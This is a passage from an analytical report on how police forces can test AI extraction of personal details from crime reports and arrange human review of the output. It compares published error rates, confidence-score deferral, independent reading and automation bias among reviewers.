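Schraagen and colleagues' test covered 250 complaints containing 1,059 details of six types. Frog found 57% of the people's names with the right boundaries and type, missed 12%, and got the boundaries or type wrong for the rest. The "miscellaneous" type covered bank accounts, phone numbers, email addresses, web addresses and usernames, which are some of the details most likely to identify a fraudster. Frog got 9% of these right and missed 60%.

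Frog's developers had not trained it to find account numbers or email addresses, but simple character patterns could have found many of them. Five company names accounted for 151 of the 156 errors on brands, so a short list of those names would have dealt with nearly all of them. Careless typing was harder to fix, and Frog correctly identified only 7 of 347 details written entirely in lower case. The study predates today's language models, so its scores are a poor guide to what a force could buy now, but its breakdown by type is still a good model for a test.

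Newer software can do much better, though the evidence on police text is thin. Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, worked with the Korean National Police Agency on scam calls, scam text messages and descriptions of crimes. They labelled 23 types of detail in 28,806 texts. GPT-4o, given instructions but no training on these texts, had an F1 of 0.61 for ordinary names and 0.28 for names of accused people. This fits the earlier point that finding a name is easier than working out the person's role. A much smaller model, Llama 8B, scored 0.92 on both after the team trained it on the labelled texts.

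Training did not help every model with every type of data. Llama 8B scored 0.94 on account numbers, but two slightly larger models with the same kind of training scored 0.09 and 0.03, despite doing well on names. A force that looked only at the average score would not notice that one of these models was useless for tracing money. The best score for malicious links was 0.54, and the team concluded that people still need to check the output. The team reported only F1 scores, so someone designing a review cannot tell whether the errors were mostly spurious entries or missed items.

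Shen and colleagues got higher scores on an easier task. Their trained model gave the exact number of deaths in 95.3% of announcements and the right province in 95.5%. Police wrote these announcements for the public, and the model did not have to extract names or phone numbers.

The *CrimeNER* benchmark is less similar to police work than its name suggests. For *Zero- and Few-Shot Named-Entity Recognition*, Lopez-Duran, Fierrez and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,568 short documents, most of them press releases from the US Department of Justice and the rest descriptions of terrorist attacks. On five broad types of detail, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.27 without examples and 0.65 with ten examples of each type. Gemini 2.5 Flash without examples had a precision of 37% and a recall of under 6%, which means it missed more than 94% of the details it should have found.

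The benchmark has two weaknesses for police use. First, the team does not report how well its annotators agreed. It argues that the annotations are good because models score about as well on them as on similar benchmarks, but a model can also get a middling score on poor annotations. Second, the benchmark has no types for victims, witnesses or phone numbers, and its type "criminal person" covers both people who committed a crime and people accused of one. Article 6 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires a distinction between suspects and convicted people, which even an extractor with a perfect score on the benchmark would not make.

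All these language models are at least a generation old. In *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026), a newer one, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an F1 of 0.873 on court judgments and UN resolutions. Every language model tested there improved when the prompt included examples of easily confused types, which a police force could try with witnesses and suspects. But professionals draft and edit judgments, so Claude Opus 4.6 would probably score lower on an officer's shorthand.

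Srbinovska and colleagues had no reference set for the Rochester reports, so they published a confidence score instead, and 54.1% of the extracted events scored at least 0.80. The team set the weights by hand. A central event such as a theft starts at 0.55, gains 0.25 if the verb has a full set of dictionary links, and loses 0.12 if the officer wrote "possibly". The score therefore measures how well an event fits the team's rules, and an event can fit them and still be wrong. The team describes the score as exploratory. Frog's own confidence scores had almost no relation to whether an entry was correct.

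The Rochester team compared the software with its six reviewers on five reports. The software's precision and recall for forced entry were both 50%. It matched the majority of reviewers on stolen items in all five reports, but software that gets 45% of reports wrong would still get five in a row right about one time in twenty.

### Errors from scanning, speech and translation

A test on clean text leaves out the mistakes that happen before extraction starts. Even a good scanner can get long numbers wrong. If it misreads one character in 200, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all eleven digits of a phone number right is 0.995¹¹, or 94.6%, so about one number in nineteen will already contain an error when it reaches the extractor.

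Scanning and clean-up can also remove clues. The Rochester reports were in capitals, and the team's software converted them to sentence case, which can leave names in lower case. Frog's results show how much this can matter. Srbinovska and colleagues say scanning and shorthand can make extraction less reliable, but do not measure how much.

Annotators must work from the original image or recording, because if they work from the converted text, they will mark a misread digit as correct. To see where errors arise, the force can run the extractor twice, once on the scanner's output and once on an accurate typed copy. If recall on phone numbers is 88% on the first and 97% on the second, scanning errors cause most of the missed numbers, and a better extractor will not fix those errors.

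The same comparison works for speech. A word error rate, such as the one Pozzi and colleagues reported, counts a misheard name the same as a misheard "the", so the force needs to know how many names and numbers are transcribed correctly. For foreign-language material, it should have someone who reads the language annotate the original. The Polish Border Guard tool translates Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian search results into Polish before it looks for details, and the published scores do not show how many details the translation loses or changes.

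### Names of different origins

An extractor may find some people's names more reliably than others. The Polish tool, for example, gives each listed first name and surname a confidence score based on how common it is, and some versions discard results with low scores. Those versions are more likely to discard a Vietnamese name that is rare in Poland than Kowalski. A trained model can have a similar weakness if its training text contained few such names.

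It also matters whether the extractor captures the whole name, because an entry that shortens a three-part name to its first part may match thousands of people. People whom a report identifies by a single name may also be at a disadvantage. Leaving boundary errors aside, Frog was right on 59% of capitalised details with several words and 36% of those with one word, though both figures cover companies and places as well as people.

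The size of the gap on police records is unknown because the Dutch, Polish and Korean teams did not report recall by the origin of the name. A force can measure it by running the extractor on the same reports with only the names changed. Suppose the extractor finds 285 of 300 English names, then 255 of the 300 Vietnamese names that replace them. Recall has fallen from 95% to 85%, and the number of missed people has tripled from 15 to 45. Only the names changed, so they must be the cause. The gap would barely show in overall recall if few people in the force's records had Vietnamese names.

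Missing a victim's name can harm that person, because police may not connect a third burglary with the first two. A suspect may welcome the same error. The force should also compare how often the extractor gives people the wrong role or falsely links them to known people in each group, since it could make more of these errors for some groups even if it found everyone's name equally well.

### Error rates by type

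The table gives the published scores by type from the Dutch and Korean studies. The languages and scoring rules differ, so it is safer to compare types within a column than software across columns. The Dutch figures show wrong entries and missed ones separately. Frog found 73% of locations, but only 27% of the locations it output were right, so a reviewer would mainly have to delete entries. For account and phone numbers, the reviewer would mainly have to find the ones Frog had missed.

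A dash in the table means the study gives no separate figure. A police force needs similar tables for its own extractor, one for each source, with precision and recall for each type of personal data and a row for each role.

| Detail | Frog, 2017: output entries that were correct | Frog, 2017: details found correctly | Frog, 2017: details missed altogether | GPT-4o without training on the texts, 2026: F1 | Llama 8B with training, 2026: F1 |
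|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 49% | 57% | 12% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Name of an accused person | – | – | – | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Location | 27% | 73% | 6% | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Organisation | 43% | 16% | 43% | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Account numbers (for Frog, also phone numbers, email and web addresses, and usernames) | 21% | 9% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Number plate | – | – | – | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Date of birth | – | – | – | 0.65 | 0.75 |
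| Product | 10% | 0% | 56% | 0.44 | 0.72 |

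## Choosing how the check is arranged

Once a police force knows which errors its extractor makes, it can decide how people will check the output. It has five main options:

- a reviewer goes down the list of entries and accepts, corrects or rejects each one (list review);
- a reviewer does the same with the source passage highlighted beside each entry;
- a reviewer reads the report without seeing the output, then compares the two sets of details;
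- two people review every entry, and a third settles their disagreements;
- a reviewer sees only the entries that the software itself scores as doubtful.

The earlier example can illustrate the reading time and errors each option involves. The extractor processed 10,000 reports and output 46,000 correct entries and 4,000 spurious ones, and it missed another 4,000 details. Suppose a reviewer rejects 75% of the spurious entries (the catch rate) and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct ones (the false rejection rate). These rates are assumptions, as are the reading times and other rates in the calculations below. Real catch rates vary with the reviewer, the workload and the screen, so a force has to measure its own rate.

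### Going down the list

At 20 seconds an entry, reviewing all 50,000 takes about 278 hours. The results are:

- Spurious entries left = 4,000 × 25% = 1,000
- Correct entries left = 46,000 × 99% = 45,540
- Precision = 45,540 ÷ 46,540 = 97.9%
- Recall = 45,540 ÷ 50,000 = 91.1%

Precision rises from 92% to 97.9%, but recall falls from 92% to 91.1%. The reviewer mistakenly removes 460 correct entries and cannot add the 4,000 details that never appeared on the list.

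How much a reviewer can correct from a list of extracted data depends on the mix of errors. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test of AI extraction from health research, found that on average 13% of the extractions were incorrect, 5% incomplete and 8% missing. A reviewer with a list could correct the incorrect and incomplete extractions, but would have to go back to the source for the missing ones.

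List review saves time only while the list is short. In the example, each report has five entries, so the reviewer spends 100 seconds on it, compared with an assumed six minutes to read it in full. At 18 entries the two methods would take equally long, and with more, reading the report would be quicker.

The saving also depends on how much the reviewer has to correct. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, extracting the data from a medical trial by hand took a median of 16.4 minutes, reviewing and amending a program's extractions took 13.8 minutes, and verifying data that a colleague had extracted took 8 minutes. The program probably left more to fix than the colleague did, so a force shouldn't estimate its reviewing time from how long supervisors take to check an officer's work.

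### Highlighting the source passage

A reviewer who sees only the list of extracted entries has to find each detail in the report, and a busy reviewer may instead just judge whether the entry looks plausible. The misread phone number 07700 900742 would pass that check. Putting the relevant passage from the report beside each entry makes the comparison easy. If this saves five seconds per entry, the review takes 208 hours instead of 278.

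*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a small trial of a similar arrangement. Two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trial papers, with AI suggestions for half of the tasks. They averaged 83 seconds a task and 85% accuracy with the suggestions, compared with 114 seconds and 80% without. They said the suggestions helped them find the relevant part of the paper quickly. But 15% of the answers were still wrong with the suggestions, and two people are too few to show how other reviewers would perform.

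The highlight helps only if the software marks the right passage. Some LLMs return a value without its position, so another program must search the source for matching text. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tried this on invoices and advertising orders for a Singapore bank and located between 85% and 98% of the extracted values on the page. They treat a value that appears nowhere on the page as a strong sign of error, so a reviewer should see a warning instead of an empty space. If a value appears several times, the program may highlight the wrong occurrence.

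The passage also has to be long enough for the reviewer to spot a mistake. If the extractor assigns Mr Lis's number to Danny, the sentence "W rang V from 07700 900142" reveals the mistake only if the reviewer can also see that W is Mr Lis. To check roles, the reviewer may need the whole report on the screen.

### The ELICIT study

Butcher and colleagues carried out the fullest test of this arrangement on criminal-justice text, using their tool ELICIT. They tested it on the judges' sentencing remarks from murder cases, which ran from 500 to 14,000 words. They also used news articles about murder trials and online chats between adults later convicted of grooming offences and decoys posing as children. For each chat, the task was to mark which of ten grooming behaviours appeared, such as building rapport or testing boundaries.

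ELICIT works in two stages. First, several imperfect programs each look for a relevant passage and suggest an answer with a confidence score. There were five programs for the court documents, ranging from a keyword search to language models that answer questions about a text. The tool estimates how reliable each program is from how often it agrees with the others, and ranks the suggestions accordingly. This technique, known as weak supervision, doesn't need a large set of hand-marked examples. Then a person sees the suggested answers beside their passages, can open a longer extract, and chooses an answer.

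The team compared the results with manual extraction and with Snorkel, which automatically combines the same programs' suggestions without a reviewer. The reviewer made five mistakes in 260 answers, which the team considers comparable to manual precision. Snorkel's precision fell below 50% for 4 of the 13 kinds of fact in the sentencing remarks and for 3 of the 10 grooming behaviours.

Recall depended mainly on how many suggestions the reviewer saw:

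| Documents | Snorkel, no reviewer | ELICIT, one suggestion per program | ELICIT, up to three per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing remarks | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Grooming chats | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

On the chats, the reviewer who saw one suggestion per program had lower recall than the software alone. Showing more suggestions fixed this but more than doubled the time per sentencing document, to 227 seconds.

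With one suggestion per program, ELICIT was still about ten times as fast as manual work on sentencing remarks of 4,000 words or more, and about twenty times as fast on the chats. Since only the manual time grows with length, a crude extrapolation suggests that the advantage would disappear at around 400 words, and many crime reports are probably shorter than that. The ELICIT results therefore support this kind of review more strongly for long interviews or seized chats than for burglary reports.

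The high precision also warrants some caution, because one of the two researchers who extracted the court facts by hand later did the reviewing with ELICIT and may have remembered some of the answers. Butcher and colleagues do not report how many wrong suggestions the reviewer rejected, so the five mistakes are not enough to calculate a catch rate.

### Reading the report independently

Somebody has to read the original report to find items the extractor missed. In this arrangement, the reviewer reads each report and records the personal data without seeing the extractor's output. A program then compares the two sets of data, and the reviewer or a colleague rechecks the report wherever they differ.

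At six minutes a report, reading all 10,000 takes 1,000 hours. Assume that the reader finds 90% of the details, records nothing false, and is no more likely to overlook a detail because the extractor missed it. The comparison then produces three groups of differences:

- 3,600 details that only the reader found
- 4,600 correct entries that the reader overlooked
- 4,000 spurious entries

Resolving these 12,200 differences at 20 seconds each adds 68 hours. If reviewers again catch 75% of spurious entries and wrongly reject 1% of correct ones, 1,000 spurious entries remain, as in list review, but recall rises to 99%. Reviewers might well catch more here, since about a third of the differences are spurious entries, compared with about one in twelve entries on the full list.

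Recovering one missed detail takes about 17 minutes of reading, whereas removing one spurious entry takes six minutes of list review. Reading everything is therefore hard to justify for burglary reports when the extractor is good. It makes more sense where the extractor has poor recall, or where a missed name could leave a child or a repeat victim without help.

People reading alone also make many mistakes. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, manual review of eye patients' charts took 25 minutes a chart and was 82% accurate, while reviewers with AI assistance reached 97%. Where the software and the first human review disagreed about complications after surgery, the software was right in 78% of cases, often because the patient had made many visits and the clinician had overlooked one entry. A police force should therefore not assume that the reader is right when the reader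 and the software disagree.

The assumption that people and software overlook different things is also optimistic. Both may miss a phone number that an officer wrote out in words or that a bad scan made illegible. Comparing the two sets will not reveal the omission, since neither contains the number.

Researchers who review medical trials use a similar method, in which two people extract the data separately. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* tests whether AI tools could replace one of them. A police force that compares an officer's reading with an extractor's output is in effect doing this, but it loses the benefit of two separate readings if the officer looks at the output first.

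### Two reviewers and a third

A second reviewer reduces the number of spurious entries that get through. If the second reviewer also catches 75% of them, and misses errors independently of the first, the 1,000 that get past the first reviewer fall to 250. But if one rejection is enough to remove an entry, the two reviewers together will also remove about 915 correct entries, roughly twice as many as one reviewer would.

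A third person can recover most of these by settling the reviewers' disagreements. The two reviewers will disagree on about 2,400 entries, 1,500 spurious and about 900 correct. If the third person always decides correctly, 250 spurious entries remain and almost no correct ones are lost. If the third person is no better than the other two, they will accept a quarter of the 1,500, leaving 625 spurious entries in total. This difference is a reason to give the job to someone with more experience or more time, and with access to the original recording or image.

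Two full reviews take 556 hours, and having a third person spend a minute on each disagreement adds 40 more. Neither step finds items that the extraction missed, and the third person never sees the 250 spurious entries that both reviewers accepted.

The figure of 250 depends on the second reviewer working independently. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and, partly for that reason, misses 60% of the errors that the first missed, 600 spurious entries remain. The second review then catches 400 errors instead of 750 in the same amount of time. Hiding the first verdict takes little effort, but many approval systems show a supervisor that a colleague has already accepted the entry.

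Reviewers tend to overlook the same errors even if they never see each other's decisions. If it is unclear who "he" is in a sentence, both may choose the same wrong person. The true figure for two separate reviewers is therefore probably above 250. A second reviewer who works from different material, such as the audio instead of the transcript, is more likely to notice what the first one missed.

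### Reviewing only the doubtful entries

Many extractors attach a confidence score to each entry, meant to show how likely the entry is to be right. A force can set a threshold, accept every entry that scores above it automatically and send the rest to a person, an arrangement researchers call deferral.

Suppose that the 10,000 entries with the lowest scores contain 70% of the spurious ones, or 2,800. A reviewer catches 2,100 of these in 56 hours. That leaves 1,900 spurious entries in the database, of which the reviewer missed 700 and nobody checked the other 1,200. Reviewing the remaining 40,000 entries would take another 222 hours and catch 900 more. Deferral therefore catches 70% of the spurious entries that list review would catch, in a fifth of the time, as long as spurious entries tend to get low scores.

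If the scores were useless, the 10,000 entries would contain only 20% of the spurious ones. Reviewers would catch 600 errors in the same 56 hours and leave 3,400.

Butcher and colleagues tested deferral on the sentencing remarks by letting software extract the facts and sending the answers with the lowest confidence scores to the reviewer. Saving 40% of the reviewer's time lowered precision by about 20% and recall by about 10%. Precision rose in a straight line as the share of reviewed answers grew, which is about what choosing answers at random would produce. A good confidence score would have made precision rise steeply at first, as the reviewer fixed the worst answers, and then more slowly.

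Deferral has worked better in a large Portuguese programme that refunds people for energy-saving home improvements. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe software that read the documents behind about 80,000 applications, averaging eleven documents per application. It compared details such as the invoice value with what the applicant had entered in the form. It marked matching details for the reviewer as needing no check and flagged the rest for a manual check.

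In a test on 200 applications, reviewers could skip about 76% of the field checks. Of roughly 7,000 outputs, 88% were accurate, and the team describes most of the remaining errors as minor or easy to spot. The software rarely overlooked a real discrepancy. But productivity rose by only about 20%, because skipping a field check does not shorten the rest of an evaluator's work. Some reviewers also lost confidence in the tool after a few false alarms.

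Unlike many extractors, the Portuguese software did not have to estimate its own certainty, because the applicant had supplied a second version of each detail. Police forces sometimes have a second version too. If a victim's phone number is already in a field of the crime record, software can compare it with the number in the narrative and flag a difference. But if a witness knows a man only as Danny, the record may contain nothing to compare the name with.

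### When confidence scores fail

A threshold works only if wrong entries get lower scores than correct ones. Researchers measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct entry scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct entry scores higher than every wrong one.

Jin and colleagues had two recent models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, extract fields from financial documents and rate their own confidence. The ratings had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.74. A bank using these ratings to decide which fields to accept automatically, with an error rate of no more than 10% among them, could accept at most 7% of the fields, and under 3% in most of the tests.

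Asking the model the same question several times does not help much. The team ran each document five times and measured how often the answers agreed, but this measure was no better than the model's own rating. Repetition exposes an error only if the model makes it inconsistently. A model that always assigns a phone number to the person named just before it will repeat any resulting error in all five runs.

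*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) found similar weaknesses when GPT-4o extracted fields from invoices. The probability that the model assigned to each piece of text as it wrote had an AUROC of 0.71, and agreement across five attempts had 0.74. Kumar's explanation is that many errors start in a blurred scan or a confusing layout, and a model can copy a misread character faithfully with high confidence. If a scanner misreads a phone number as 07700 900742, the extractor will likewise output it with high confidence, and the entry will skip review.

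Wrong roles can also get high confidence scores. In one of Jin and colleagues' cases, the model confused the sender of an invoice with the recipient and gave its answer a confidence of 0.95, though both names were easy to read on the page. A similar error in a police report would be recording a witness as a suspect. A confidence threshold could let that entry through while sending a smudged street name to the reviewer.

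Adding evidence from outside the model can improve the scores. Jin and colleagues added checks on how legible the text was, whether the value was in the field's usual position and had a valid format, and whether a second model gave the same answer. AUROC rose above 0.9, and the bank could automatically accept between 49% and 72% of fields with errors in at most 10% of them. With a 5% error limit, it could accept between 28% and 68%.

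Kumar's version has the model read each document twice, with different prompts. Asking for a particular field makes the model more likely to invent a value if the field is absent. Asking what the document contains makes invention less likely, but the model may miss something inconspicuous. An entry is suspect when the two readings disagree. Combining this disagreement with measures of scan quality gave an AUROC of 0.93.

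Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy among the most confident 80% of fields. That figure cannot be right if only 73% of all the test fields were correct, as the paper also states. Even if every correct field were among that 80%, accuracy there would be at most about 92%. The test also had only 267 fields. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the accuracy figure, because Jin and colleagues found much the same pattern on larger sets.

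These improvements may not carry over to police narratives. In Jin and colleagues' method, a field's position on the page accounted for about half of the influence on the score, and they say this part is weakest on documents with unfamiliar layouts. An officer's free text has no fixed place for a suspect's name, so the method suits referrals and standard forms better. Kumar found that scores for free-text fields were too high even after training.

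A force that buys confidence scores should also ask how the supplier calculates them, because the method matters. One method that uses little compute is to have a single LLM call rate every field in a record at once. Goh and Mueller (2026) argue in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* that this spreads the model's limited processing capacity over all the fields and can divide it badly between them.

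A limit on errors among automatically accepted entries can also be too loose to require any review. In the running example, only 8% of the entries are spurious, so a force could accept every entry unseen and still meet a 10% limit. Because the limit is an average, a force that keeps errors to 3% overall could still have 15% errors among suspects, if suspects are a small share of the entries. It therefore needs a separate limit for each role and for each type of detail. The force also has to set the threshold again when it changes the extractor or starts processing a new kind of record, because a given score may then correspond to a different error rate.

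However good the scores are, they cannot flag missed items, which have no entry to score.

### Two police systems built around human review

*Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* (Maoro and Geierhos, 2025) presents a prototype for German police reports in which an investigator can challenge anything the software extracts. "Contestable" here means that users can understand, question and correct the software's output. The software classifies the type of crime, marks people, places, objects and other details in the text, and then links them, for example by recording who was at a location.

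The investigator sees the full report with the extracted details highlighted in colour, along with a diagram of the links and a map. The unmarked text is also visible, so the investigator has a chance to notice details the software missed. The investigator can add, change or delete details and links. The system stores the corrections as new versions, so others can see what the software predicted and what a person changed. Deleting a detail also deletes the links that depend on it. After correcting the details, the investigator can request new links and must check those too.

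The software was good at finding mentions of people, with precision of about 93%, but much weaker at linking them to places and times. Only 56% of those links were correct, and it found 54% of the links it should have. It displays confidence scores for the type of crime. Maoro and Geierhos decided against explaining each prediction, partly because the software makes thousands for every report.

That volume is also a problem for the reviewer. The 751 reports the team annotated contain on average about 43 details and 38 links each. At 20 seconds per item, checking them all would take 27 minutes per report, much longer than reading it. An investigator would have to choose what to check, and the study does not test how well people choose.

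Maoro and Geierhos measured only the software's accuracy and left a study of users to future work. Nobody outside the team took part. The reports they used were press releases without names, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would handle the names and phone numbers in an internal police file.

The other system drafts reports instead of extracting entries, but it enforces review more strictly. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, describe a product of Axon, the American body-camera company that employs most of them. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and an LLM turns the transcript into a draft. Where the transcript lacks something the report needs, the model leaves a marked gap for the officer to fill. The officer cannot continue until they have edited every gap, and must then sign with their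 full name.

The officer also enters the type of incident and the severity of the charge, but the LLM never receives either. Axon aims to keep the draft to what the transcript supports and prevent the model from drawing conclusions about a suspect.

At the time of the paper, 326 police agencies were piloting the system. Officers rated its drafts 4.46 out of 5 on average and said it saved them about 22 minutes a report. In a separate blind comparison, 24 experts rated 113 pairs of reports, with one report in each pair written using the system. The assisted reports scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

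None of these figures measures how accurately the officers reviewed the drafts. To measure that, the team would have had to compare the drafts and signed reports with the recordings, and count the errors that officers corrected and those they left in. A report can score highly for coherence and still attribute a statement to the wrong person.

The compulsory edits prevent an officer from submitting an untouched draft, at least when the draft contains gaps. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that they also give officers an opportunity and an incentive to read the rest. But the gaps mark where the model lacked information, so, like a confidence threshold, they direct attention only to problems the software detected. If the transcript attributes one speaker's words to another, the draft may repeat the error in a fluent sentence with no gap in it.

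### Combining the arrangements

The table compares the results for the running example, using the rates and times assumed above. Highlighting has the same catch rate as plain list review here, but in practice its rate could be higher or lower.

| Arrangement | Staff hours | Spurious entries left | Recall | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 4,000 | 92.0% | All errors |
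| List review | 278 | 1,000 | 91.1% | Missed items |
| List review beside the source passage | 208 | 1,000 | 91.1% | Missed items, and errors that only the wider context reveals |
| Independent reading, then comparison | 1,068 | 1,000 | 99.0% | Details that both reader and software overlook |
| Two independent reviewers and a third | 596 | 250 to 625 | 92.0% | Missed items, and errors that both reviewers accept |
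| Review of the 10,000 least confident entries | 56 | 1,900 | 91.9% | Missed items, and confident errors |

A force can combine different arrangements. Suppose that 2,000 of the 50,000 entries name someone as a suspect. Having two people independently check each of these, whatever its confidence score, takes 22 hours. Reviewing the 10,000 least confident entries takes 56 hours, and reading 1,000 of the reports in full takes 100 hours. The total is 178 hours, 100 fewer than a plain list review of everything would take.

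This mixture would leave more spurious entries in the database than list review, perhaps close to 1,900, but fewer of them would label an innocent person a suspect. The full reading would also recover about 360 missed details if the force picked the reports at random, and more if it picked them from the sources where its tests showed the lowest recall. For most forces, that seems a better use of the time than spending 20 seconds on every street name.

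## Why reviewers miss errors

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers reject 75% of spurious entries, whatever the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that online workers checking extracted figures caught 82% of misread digits but only 31% of the values that broke the task's rules. Most of the other evidence comes from doctors, medical annotators and passport officers. None of these experiments tested police staff, so they are more useful for explaining why reviewers miss errors than for predicting how many a police reviewer will miss.

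### Trusting the software

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into commission errors (following wrong output) and omission errors (failing to act because the software gave no prompt). A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting the incorrect entry "Tomasz Lis, suspect" with the burglary report open on the screen, and an omission error by failing to notice that the software left out his phone number.

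Beck and colleagues explain missed errors using research on people who check the codes assigned to survey answers. Checkers save effort where they can, rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, trust sources they like, and expect a system to behave logically rather than randomly. A reviewer who has seen the extractor get a difficult surname right may therefore assume it will not confuse a neighbour with a burglar.

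According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion*, the clearest measurement of automation bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

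Police reviewers can check most entries against the report, so they may be less easily misled than the radiologists. But another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline. A person's role is often the hardest detail to verify in a police report, so automation bias may be strongest when reviewers check roles.

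Not every study finds an effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A classifier did no better than chance (F1 of 0.57) at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how often the doctors rejected a wrong statement, which is what a police force needs to know about its reviewers.

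### Starting from a pre-filled page

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the extractor has already highlighted its entries in a police report, the highlights draw the reviewer's attention, and the remaining text can seem already searched.

People also leave things out when they work without software. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled over 10,000 texts with attributes of the speaker, such as male, female or vegetarian. For eight of the nine labels, their precision was above 90%, but recall was often only about 50%. A language model found some of what they had missed. These figures come from a subset that concentrated on disagreements, so recall on the whole collection was probably higher. Still, to show that pre-filled entries cause omissions, a study has to compare what people omit with and without them.

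Two studies of removing identifiers from medical records compare marking text unaided with reviewing text already marked by machine. *Web-Based Application Based on Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning* (Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues, 2023) had one experienced annotator mark names, birth dates, phone numbers, addresses and ID numbers in 100 hospital notes unaided, then in another 100 that a model had already marked. With the model's marks, recall rose from 97.6% to 98.9%, precision fell from 99.9% to 99.6%, and the time taken fell from 98 minutes to 58.

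Pre-filling reduced omissions overall, mostly because the annotator found more of the names. Precision and recall for phone numbers both fell slightly, from 100% to 96.7%, but one missed number and one spurious one among about thirty would produce that drop, so it may be chance. The annotator did all the pre-filled notes last, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, had two people annotate 2,100 Australian pathology reports in three ways, with 700 reports for each:

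- one person annotated from scratch and the other checked the result (37 hours in total);
- both annotated separately and then settled their differences (55 hours);
- a rule-based program marked the reports, one person corrected the marks and the other checked them (28 hours).

The less experienced annotator always went first or worked separately. Measured against the final agreed version, that person's recall was 95.5% and 94.1% when working from scratch, and 94.4% when correcting the program's output. The program had found only about 82% to 85% of the details the annotators marked, so the annotator added most of what it had missed. Jonnagaddala and colleagues still recommend annotating from scratch with a second person checking, because that produced the highest quality. They also cite a French study in which pre-filling seemed to improve quality but saved no time, and an English-language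 study that found no significant difference in quality or time.

These results contain little evidence of serious anchoring. But the annotators were reading the full text to find every identifier. A reviewer told only to check the highlighted entries has little reason to read the rest.

The way researchers score such studies can also hide anchoring. Liu and colleagues built their reference set by having two people correct the existing annotations, so a name that the model, the annotator and both correctors overlooked would not count as missed. Beck and colleagues note that when studies measure quality by how closely annotators agree, annotators who start from the same suggestions may agree because they share the software's mistakes. They cite evidence that people make fairly random errors when working alone but more systematic ones when correcting software output. A force that builds its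 reference set by correcting its extractor's output would therefore overestimate the accuracy of both the extractor and the reviewers.

### Errors that look right

Beck and colleagues ran the experiment closest to list review. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a figure, "according to the AI", for one year and category of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect with the table in front of them. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and the wrong ones copied the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

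The share of wrong figures that participants caught depended heavily on the type of error. The police examples are rough equivalents.

| Error in the figure | Participants who caught it | Similar error in a police entry |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or invented digits | 82% | 07700 900742 instead of 07700 900142 |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | Mr Lis's phone number assigned to Danny |
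| A figure that breaks the task's rules | 31% | A man whom the report only mentions, recorded as a suspect |

A participant who looks carefully will notice a wrong digit because the figure does not appear in the table. If the figure is real but comes from the wrong cell, a participant who searches for it will find it and may stop there. With a rule error, everything visible matches. To catch it, participants had to remember, for example, that a figure must cover the whole company, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

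Rules also led participants to reject a correct figure. Recognising that it was correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A police force that tells its reviewers to apply the legal definition of a suspect should expect some of them to reject correct entries as well as accept wrong ones.

The participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on those with a right one, so they apparently did not look harder when a figure was wrong.

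Newer models still make errors of this kind. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic research. Most faulty answers were partly correct but missed a minor detail, and outright inventions were less common. Some faulty answers attached a surgical technique to the wrong operation, such as a patient's first operation instead of the later one to revise it. The technique did appear in the paper, much as Mr Lis's number appears in the burglary report.

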